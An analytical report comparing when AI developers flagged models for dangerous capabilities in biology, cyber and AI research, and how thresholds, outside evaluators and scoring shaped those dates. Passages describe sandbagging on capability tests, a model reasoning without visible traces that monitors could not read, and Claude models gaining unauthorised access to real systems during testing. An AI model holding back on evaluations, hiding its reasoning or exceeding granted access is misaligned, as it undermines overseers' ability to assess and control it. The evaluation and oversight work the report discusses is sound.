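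OpenAI and Irregular also measured different things. OpenAI concentrated on a few valuable targets to find out whether Astra could ever succeed, and did not publish how many runs failed. Irregular's 226 challenges give a better idea of how often Astra succeeds across many kinds of target.

OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's experts at first misjudged how well protected their browser target was, and outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's targets with Irregular's because OpenAI has withheld their names.

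OpenAI's browser attack is stronger evidence that the ability exists, because one confirmed success outweighs failures under tighter conditions. Irregular's results are better evidence of how many hardened systems Astra could break into, and those results alone would have given OpenAI good reason to keep its August wording longer. The disagreement is therefore about how sure OpenAI could be in September, and it would not put cyber after biology in the order in which models neared the thresholds.

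### Biology

SecureBio tested several versions of Astra before its release, including one that did not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off its production filters for the capability tests. Astra set SecureBio records of 57.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 57.7 percent on a newer version of the test. On other question sets, it matched GPT-5.6 Sol or did worse.

| Outside tester | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
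|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular | Long attacks, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| SecureBio | Questions on human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| SecureBio | A further question set, WCB | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| SecureBio | Rebuilding published biological AI models (share of original performance) | 69% | 83% |
| SecureBio | Evading the screening of DNA orders | 0.726 | 0.728 |

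SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores models on question sets, but OpenAI does not. If a model mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong, SecureBio's method gives it a higher score than it would have earned by answering every question. Small score differences between models on these sets are therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than another.

Astra improved more clearly on longer projects. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, its versions reached 83 percent of the originals' performance across six tasks. It was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate plausible new proteins within the time and computing power allowed.

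On the screening test, Astra's average score barely changed, but one of its answers was the first to earn full credit for both its strategy and getting past the screening. SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice.

These results broadly support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra High but not Critical. They also suggest more progress than OpenAI's four prediction tests did, because none of those tests measures whether a model can carry out a computational project from start to finish. However, rebuilding a published model is ordinary scientific work and is far from designing a dangerous pathogen.

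Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence also agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but thought Anthropic relied too heavily on the judgment of a few specialists. Only three experts had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's abilities. In that test, people had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, worth about $50 at public prices. By the reviewers' estimate, the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of biological and chemical risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for autonomy.

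Mowshowitz accepted that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, but asked Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its decision. In one of Anthropic's exercises, no team using the model produced a plan that scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Without a stated cutoff, outsiders can agree that these scores are low but cannot check whether Anthropic applied its own rule.

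The date a model reaches a threshold depends even more on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 report said its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

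Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to flag biology as upper-tier, at least as a precaution, by August 2026, about when OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical abilities in cyber. This is the strongest objection to the finding that cyber reached the upper tier first, but it isn't decisive, because "might give significant uplift" is a weaker claim than a finding that a model has the ability, and OpenAI's own biology tests showed no Critical result.

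An outside audit could have examined this change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one for these risk reports. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### AI research

METR disagreed with Anthropic more about AI research than outsiders did about cyber or biology, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. For a 2025 review, METR received the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to place Claude Opus 4 below its autonomy threshold.

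In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey used to support the finding. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR accepted the conclusion for two other reasons. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. These reasons were reasonably reassuring by May, but much of the evidence was not available when Anthropic decided in February.

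The review also came late. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier. Similarly, when METR judged in November that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic had since tested newer models. An outside review that takes months can correct the historical record, but it comes too late to prompt a timely warning from the company.

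For the November review, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of internal data. Lorica noted that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the following year.

METR's dating would put the early warning nearly four months before Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically faster progress. However, calling it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early warning threshold is not the same as finding that they had.

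Outsiders had less information to work with at OpenAI. According to the critique of its framework, AI self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluator. The card listed two for biology and three for cyber. It even listed one for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The critique argued that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI has so much money at stake.

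METR, an outside evaluator, tested some of the same abilities in other OpenAI models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations measured what the models could do but did not establish whether the models met OpenAI's definition of High.

For Astra, OpenAI reported outside results in biology and cyber but relied on its own five tests for self-improvement. So no outside result shows whether Astra belonged below High in September, or whether OpenAI should have raised its November flag earlier. Better evidence may also be harder to produce. Kinniment and colleagues warned that month that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

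### Access, payment and the right to publish

AISI and CAISI are government bodies, METR and SecureBio are non-profits, and Irregular is a company. METR received only free access to models from Anthropic for its investigation. What an evaluator could see and how much it could publish varied even between reviews of the same company.

| Outside work at Anthropic | Access | Control over publication |
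|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions but can require some redactions |

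In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after Anthropic commented but changed no conclusions. A veto can still influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, and readers cannot measure that effect.

For the larger assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but it affects AI research more than the other domains because the best evidence of faster research is often a description of how a company sped it up.

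The terms became more open in October 2026, when Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's expectations of such evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

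A month before those terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, too small and too weak to check it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic.

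METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. It publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and suggested in November that the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. But Gyges also argued that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and the new terms do not clearly change that.

Even a fully independent evaluator may lack time or information. AISI had limited time to study how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and could not finish the tests in which the model works as an agent. On long cyber simulations, the version AISI used was missing up to 80 percent of the model's reasoning summaries.

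Those gaps matter because Astra could do more without writing down its reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without any visible reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI thought some of the problems might have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, outsiders would find it harder to notice a model holding back on a dangerous-capability test, and they might confirm a developer's low rating only because the model had held back.

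### Developers missing from the record

Almost all the reports that date a model's approach to a dangerous threshold come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI, Meta and Chinese developers have published much less about how close their models are, so outside tests are often the best evidence about those models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 assessment, is useful because it applied the same tests to 18 models from seven developers. The developers included Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, but not xAI. Anyone could download the weights of 13 of the models.

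| Danger | Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models past the early warning line |
| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out that most models were past it |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models past it |
| Cyberattacks | No model past it |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past it |

This order supports the developers' decision to flag biology before AI research. It seems to conflict with Google's cyber alert that spring, possibly because the laboratory tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that had set off the alert. The laboratory also tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the more capable Opus 4. It set its own warning lines, so the results cannot confirm that any model crossed a company's threshold.

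Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model they can download, and the developer can't redact the results. METR, for example, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, in 2025. But such tests don't cover versions a company has kept private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models for a report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

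Including the missing companies could change the dates more easily than the order. Grok 4 came close to GPT-5 on SecureBio's pathogen questions, so xAI might have flagged it for biological risk in 2025 if it had used OpenAI's standard. The order would reverse only if a developer outside the main three had reached a cyber or AI research threshold much earlier without announcing it. The Shanghai results make that unlikely for the publicly available models tested in mid-2025, but they cannot exclude it for private models or later releases.

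## Whether the thresholds were equally hard to reach

A developer may flag one domain before another because it set a lower threshold there, even if models were improving equally fast in both. That is part of the reason persuasion reached Medium first in 2024. It could also explain why biology led at the lower tier in 2025, or why cyber led at the upper tier in 2026.

There is no common unit of difficulty for making a virus, breaking into a network and running an AI experiment, but the written thresholds allow a rough comparison of whom a model has to help, how much of the work it has to do itself, and which baseline the developer uses.

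### The lower tier

OpenAI's 2025 framework offers the fairest comparison, because one company wrote all three High thresholds at the same time.

| High threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables the person to create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
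| Cyber | No particular person | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations | "Existing bottlenecks", with no stated year |
| AI self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher | Have the same effect as a very capable mid-career research engineer | The same researchers in 2024 |

The biology threshold requires the model to do the least, because it only has to help a person who still does the laboratory work. In cyber, the model has to automate the job. Automating a complete attack of a familiar kind counts as High in cyber, while automating the whole process of making a known, regulated biological agent counts as Critical in biology.

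A cyber threshold written like OpenAI's biology one would have required only meaningful help for a beginner with a known kind of attack, and models would probably have met it well before February 2026. OpenAI would have had little reason to flag ChatGPT agent under a biology threshold written like the cyber one, because the agent could search the web and run code but could not do laboratory work.

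The biological threshold is stricter about who must benefit. It requires a model to help beginners, who need far more help than experts, so o1-preview was rated only Medium in 2024 even though it could already help experts. The help must also enable a beginner to create the threat. Taken literally, that is a high bar, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models provides little evidence that they had reached it.

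The baselines as written also make the biology threshold easier to reach. OpenAI's biology baseline is the tools of 2021, which predate ChatGPT, so a model gets credit for everything chatbots have added since. The baseline of OpenAI's researchers in 2024 is harder to beat, because they already had strong language models. Google compares models in its weapons, cyber and manipulation categories with a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline probably mattered less in practice, because OpenAI set its biology marks by how well biologists answered the questions and did not test people who had only the tools of 2021.

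The self-improvement threshold is the broadest because it describes an effect on a whole company. A model could do very well on programming tests and still fall short, because researchers spend much of their time on work other than programming.

### The upper tier

Each of OpenAI's Critical thresholds has two alternative routes, and a model needs only the easier one.

| Upper-tier threshold | One route | Alternative |
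|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human help |
| OpenAI, cyber | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help | Devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months |
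| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for scarce, world-leading experts in creating a new weapon | None |

The Critical threshold in cyber now requires more autonomy than the one in biology, which a model can reach by working with an expert. The cyber threshold also requires success against "many" systems, while one dangerous new threat is enough in biology.

What counts as new differs greatly between cyber and biology. Every zero-day is new by definition, and security researchers find them routinely. OpenAI's example for biology is an agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class on the US health authorities' list, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. A model can therefore reach Critical in cyber by doing, alone and at scale, what skilled people already do, while in biology it has to help create a new agent of this kind, which hardly anyone has done.

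The distance between the tiers differs for the same reason. In cyber, a model moves from High towards Critical as it gets better at finding and exploiting flaws, but in biology Critical requires design skills that High does not. OpenAI's models took about seven months to get from the first High flag to Critical in cyber, and had not done so in biology after 16 months. The wording of the thresholds accounts for some of that gap, but it can't account for all of it, because Astra improved far more on its predecessor in cyber than on the hardest biology tests.

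The companies' upper thresholds for AI research are far apart. OpenAI's second route requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would pass Anthropic's threshold but be well short of OpenAI's.

### How the bars moved

Developers also rewrote many of these thresholds between 2023 and 2026, sometimes as their models approached them.

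Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply ASL-3 safeguards, and measured it partly with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing, explaining that abilities at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

This revision could have changed the order. By METR's estimates, models' time horizons entered the two-to-eight-hour range in the second half of 2025. Under the old rule, autonomy might have triggered strong safeguards then, after biology but before cyber. METR and Anthropic used different tasks, so the date is only approximate.

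OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the reduction from four capability levels to two. The change removed Medium, the only level that persuasion had reached before the other categories, though it didn't directly alter when any category reached High. It also left outsiders with no published rating between Medium in early 2025 and High, which came in February 2026 for cyber and November 2026 for self-improvement.

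OpenAI also changed the wording of High. In the 2023 version, a model could reach High in biology by helping an expert develop a new threat. In the 2025 version, only helping novices still counts. This made High somewhat harder to reach, but OpenAI still rated its models Medium under the old wording in February 2025, so the change delayed the biology flag by a few months at most. Biology would still have come before cyber without it.

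OpenAI slightly relaxed the description of targets in its cyber threshold, from well-defended to "reasonably hardened". The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate concern about the new thresholds, especially the cyber one.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold of fully automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy dropped that threshold and kept a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress. Of all the revisions, this is the one most likely to have kept a model from being flagged, because a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, arrived in April.

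The rewrite did add a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage important work. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it considers this threat applicable to that model and some earlier ones. Counting it as an autonomy flag would put Anthropic about six months ahead of OpenAI. But the threshold depends partly on how much access and trust people have given a model, so it doesn't measure ability alone.

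For known biological weapons, Anthropic's new policy kept the description of people with basic technical backgrounds, so it probably would not have changed the timing of the May 2025 flag. The new policy still left cyber out, so it could not have changed any cyber date. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

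Anthropic reworded two thresholds in changes made on 2 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The Next Web covered the rewording later, alongside the company's August 2026 risk report.

| Threshold | Wording in February 2026 | Wording from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost; or progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration looks likely |
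| CB-2 | A model could significantly help attackers, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model could replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could create and use a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19 without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

Anthropic clarified in its April change that "doubling" referred to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity. Under the productivity reading, Opus 4.5 might already have qualified in November 2025 if Anthropic had trusted its staff's own estimates.

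The choice of baseline may matter more now. METR's estimate of 1.9 times uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If progress in that period was more than about 5 percent faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, the same estimate would exceed twice that average (1.9 × 1.053 is 2.0), and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under the February wording. METR's comparison does not reach back to 2018, so its figures don't show whether progress was that much faster. Even so, a flag in autumn 2026 would have come after OpenAI's Critical flag in cyber.

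The July revision also excludes a case in which AI doubles the pace of research but other factors offset the gain. This probably didn't change any date by August, because Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

Critics objected more strongly to the new CB-2 wording. Anthropic called it a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card and thought its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would still hold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called it a "strictly harder threshold to pass" and pointed out that the policy's list of changes describes it as a revision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, also concluded that the change raised the bar. The post questioned Anthropic's reliance on the claim that Opus 4.8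 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 had done better on two of the biological tests.

Replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than giving significant help, as the critics say. But the new threshold is not strictly harder to reach, because Anthropic also lowered the amount of damage the weapon must be able to do, from far more than COVID-19 caused to a comparable amount.

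The uplift that Anthropic conceded in its August report matches only the first half of the old biology threshold. The second half required that the help extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19, and The Next Web's account does not establish that it did. This weakens the argument that the old wording would have forced an upper-tier biology flag by August 2026.

In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, called a tracked level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that could evade oversight, but none for cyber. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of GovAI's staff, notes that the new weapons level differs from the critical one only in covering "significant" rather than "severe" harm. Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

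If Google's lower biology level had existed in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached it then. That would still have been after Anthropic's biology flag and Google's own cyber alert, so the order would not change. In future, a Gemini model could reach a biology level before a cyber one simply because Google has an easier level in biology.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework now that models were reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023.

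### What counted as proof

Developers would date even identically worded thresholds differently if they required different evidence. The biology flags of 2025 were precautionary, as was OpenAI's first High flag in cyber. At the upper cyber tier, OpenAI stopped using the words "cannot rule out" only after it saw Astra break into real software. No comparable demonstration supports any of the biology flags.

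A threshold's wording can also set a standard of proof. Google's weapons threshold concerns the harm expected if attackers had the model, so Google can judge a model before anyone uses it. One of its AI research thresholds applies only when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. A newly trained model can't meet that condition, however capable it is. OpenAI's fivefold test has a similar delay because the faster progress must last several months.

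Saturated tests, which no longer distinguish between strong models, add to the difference. A developer that has to show a model is far enough below a threshold tends to flag the model when a test saturates, because the test no longer provides evidence that the model is safe. This is roughly what happened with Opus 4 in biology.

When its AI research tests neared saturation in November 2025, Anthropic relied more on staff surveys and its own judgment instead of raising a precautionary flag. It conceded in February 2026 that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. By August 2026, its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that this made it less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system. If Anthropic had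 treated AI research as it treated biology, it might have raised a precautionary flag between November 2025 and February 2026, at about the time OpenAI flagged cyber.

How refusals are scored can also determine whether a model passes. OpenAI's adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers, while SecureBio's method excludes refused questions. On OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra's figures imply that 63 percent of all questions were answered correctly and 27 percent were refused, which gives a score of 90 percent by OpenAI's method and about 86 percent by SecureBio's.

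| Scoring rule | Unwritten knowledge (mark: 80%) | Published procedures (mark: 54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 63% | 41% |
| Refused questions left out | 86% | 43% |
| Refusals count as correct | 90% | 45% |

Astra passes the first test under two of the three rules and fails the second under all of them. Counting refusals as correct can only raise a score, so it makes a model more likely to be flagged. That is sensible for a company trying not to miss a danger, but it is a poor way to find out which ability emerged first.

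In cyber tests, refusals and filters tend to hide a model's progress unless testers remove them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. Someone who tested only the public version would have dated the improvement too late.

### The flags under one standard

One way to remove these differences is to date each domain by when its ability was "shown in practice". This means there is public evidence that a model did what the threshold describes, or something harmless and very close to it, with real people, software or laboratory materials. Neither a written test nor a developer's inability to rule out the ability is enough.

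| Domain and tier | First flag | Shown in practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | May 2025 | Not yet | No significant benefit on the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial |
| Cyber, lower | February 2026 | April 2026, or September 2025 on a looser reading | Mythos Preview's zero-days in major software; the espionage campaign that used Claude |
| AI research, lower | November 2026 | Autumn 2026 | METR's inside assessment of Anthropic |
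| Biology, upper | None | Not yet | No public demonstration |
| Cyber, upper | August 2026 | September 2026, if two hardened products are enough | Astra's attacks on a current browser and an operating system |
| AI research, upper | None | Not yet | METR's estimate of 1.9 times, just short of Anthropic's doubling |

At the lower tier, biology drops from first to last, cyber moves up to first, and AI research moves up to second. Cyber remains first at the upper tier.

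The September 2025 date for cyber is more doubtful than the April 2026 date, because people still chose the targets and made the main decisions in the earlier case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, discovered later, in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from a member of the US Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The incidents show that models could attack live systems, but not that those systems were well defended.

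The AI research date is the least certain in the table. METR studied Anthropic, while the November flag is for OpenAI's model under OpenAI's threshold. METR's view that AI caused most of the recent speed-up is also tentative. But a company whose models were improving almost twice as fast, mostly because of AI, would plausibly have passed OpenAI's High level.

Biology has the weakest evidence of real use. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models. An Associated Press story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO described the biological cases as research that could have led to weapons. The cases are evidence that people tried, but Anthropic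 blocked the work, so they don't establish whether the model's help would have been enough.

Requiring a capability to be "shown in practice" also biases the order, because domains where experiments are quick and safe appear earlier. OpenAI's experts could see within two days whether Astra had broken into a browser, while the laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks and still did not include the most direct test. The "cannot rule out" standard has the opposite effect, moving domains where experiments are slow or forbidden earlier in the order. At the lower tier, biology probably belongs somewhere between first and last, but the public evidence doesn't place it more precisely.

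### Thresholds set by harm

Developers could fairly reply that they never meant the thresholds to be equally hard to reach, since OpenAI and Google both set theirs by the risk of severe harm. If helping a beginner with biology could lead to a pandemic, while helping a beginner hacker usually leads to a smaller crime, the biology threshold ought to be easier to reach.

This is a good defence of the policies, because a safety team needs to know when a model becomes dangerous and gains nothing from delaying biology safeguards until cyber capabilities catch up. If it is right, the order of the flags shows when developers thought each danger had become serious enough to act on, rather than how quickly models were improving in each field.

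The reply works less well for self-improvement. OpenAI says that when a model reaches the High threshold, progress may be starting to accelerate and the company will need time to prepare for Critical. It chose the level to give itself enough warning, so severe harm may not be close at that point.

Not every revision can be explained by harm, either. A developer that learns more about how attacks work has good reason to change a threshold, and Anthropic gave this reason for rewording CB-2. But it made the change in May 2026, shortly before it found Mythos 5 a much less clear case than earlier models. Mowshowitz expects companies to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, when crossing it seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview despite having no cyber threshold.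 He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, because the thresholds were originally meant to get agreement on the response in advance.

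## Why biological flags came before cyber and autonomy flags

The first lower-tier flag in biology came more than eight months before the first in cyber and about 18 months before the first in AI research. That order is partly due to how the thresholds are worded. Five other explanations are worth testing, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: models could give expert advice before they could carry out long tasks reliably | Domains where advice is enough come first |
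| Shared work: in biology a person does the laboratory work, so the model supplies only part of the task | Models reach thresholds for helping people before thresholds for acting alone |
| Caution: developers act on weaker evidence where the harm is extreme and unsafe to test | Biology flags rest on doubt, and other flags need more proof |
| Testing: biology had expert-written tests and outside partners first | Flags follow the arrival of good tests |
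| Training: practice on tasks with checkable answers later helped hacking more than laboratory biology | Cyber overtakes biology in later models |

Any explanation of why biological flags came first has to account for some awkward facts. Google's first alert was for cyber. At OpenAI, cyber was the last domain to be rated Medium but the first to reach Critical. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did not do significantly better on the core tasks than novices without it.

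### Advice and action

Language models learned a lot of biology incidentally, from the scientific papers, books and online discussions in their training data. Anthropic made this point in September 2025 and said that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below virologists on troubleshooting questions to scoring comfortably above them. Models were also scoring among the top 1 percent of Biology Olympiad contestants, according to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on LessWrong.

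All four of OpenAI's tests for a High rating in biology involve answering questions about laboratory work, while its cyber tests require the model to break into a system. A model that knows a lot but often fails at long tasks would do well on the biology tests and badly on the cyber tests. That fits OpenAI's Medium ratings, which came five months earlier in biology than in cyber.

The laboratory trial shows the same contrast within biology. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models. Molecular cloning was harder because the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend exact fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

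Knowledge alone can't explain when the flags came, however, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten virologists on written questions and Anthropic had not flagged it. The trial also suggests that advice was not enough to get most novices through the work. The models' knowledge therefore helps explain why their test results looked alarming, but it is weaker evidence that they were dangerous.

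Under the shared-work explanation, a model has less to do when a person does the physical work and supplies the equipment and materials. Google's cyber results give this some support, since Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for helping attackers but not the one for attacking autonomously. Google DeepMind reported that the model solved only one of the 13 hardest challenges in a set of tests for autonomous attacks.

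But Google's biology level also concerned help given to people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not trigger that alert because, according to Google, it could not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of an attack. Sharing the work between model and user therefore can't explain why one kind of help neared its threshold before the other.

This explanation is weaker for OpenAI's upper tier, Critical, which requires more autonomy in cyber than in biology. If the order depended mainly on whether a model could share the work with a person, biology should have reached Critical first.

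It also assumes that the person can do their share. According to Ho and Berg, sceptics object that laboratory work needs physical skill that people learn only by doing it, and that few people have access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg think sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill at least somewhat. The trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, but very few people finished the core tasks.

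### Caution

Developers mostly attribute the early biological flags to caution. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the company's first High flag, argues that waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be would be unacceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but wanted to act early because the stakes were high. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Perrigo that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out the risk.

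Anthropic gave two reasons for worrying about biology. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. The materials are also getting easier to obtain, as DNA synthesis becomes cheaper and suppliers sell standardised laboratory kits, so a lack of knowledge may be one of the larger obstacles left.

Caution is a good explanation for the lower-tier flags. Anthropic and OpenAI raised their first biology flags because they could not rule out the danger. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as precautionary. A trial that shows no significant benefit doesn't contradict a precautionary flag.

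Anthropic raised its biological flag after its own pilot study found no visible benefit from using Claude. In the 2024 pilot, eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic considered the pilot too small to be conclusive, but took the result as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people believed.

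*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that if the groups with and without AI both succeed in such a test, the danger is real but AI doesn't cause it, so safeguards on models would probably do little to reduce it. Anthropic's caution seems to have reflected how dangerous biology is in general, as well as how much Claude added to that danger.

Developers have some reason to be less cautious about cyber than about biology. Defenders can't recall a biological virus once it is spreading, but a model that can find software flaws also helps them fix those flaws. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to weigh that benefit when they set safeguards.

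OpenAI's first statements about High and Critical cyber abilities were also precautionary, so caution was not limited to biology. Caution seems to lead to a flag only when test results are no longer reassuring. OpenAI did not flag GPT-6 Astra as a model that might help create a new pathogen, because its scores were below all four cutoffs OpenAI had set. Caution alone should have made OpenAI even quicker to flag this risk, which is about the worst harm its framework covers and one of the hardest to test for.

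OpenAI may also have worried less about new pathogens in 2025. Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, told Fortune (2025) that the company was more concerned about people reproducing threats that experts already knew well. He said this field needed "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

Companies probably found it easier to flag biological risk as a precaution because a company that has already built most of the safeguards gives up little by declaring that a model needs them. By June 2025, OpenAI had put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3 and other models that it rated below High. This explanation is an inference, but it also fits Anthropic, which decided to use its ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model required them.

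### Tests and outside partners

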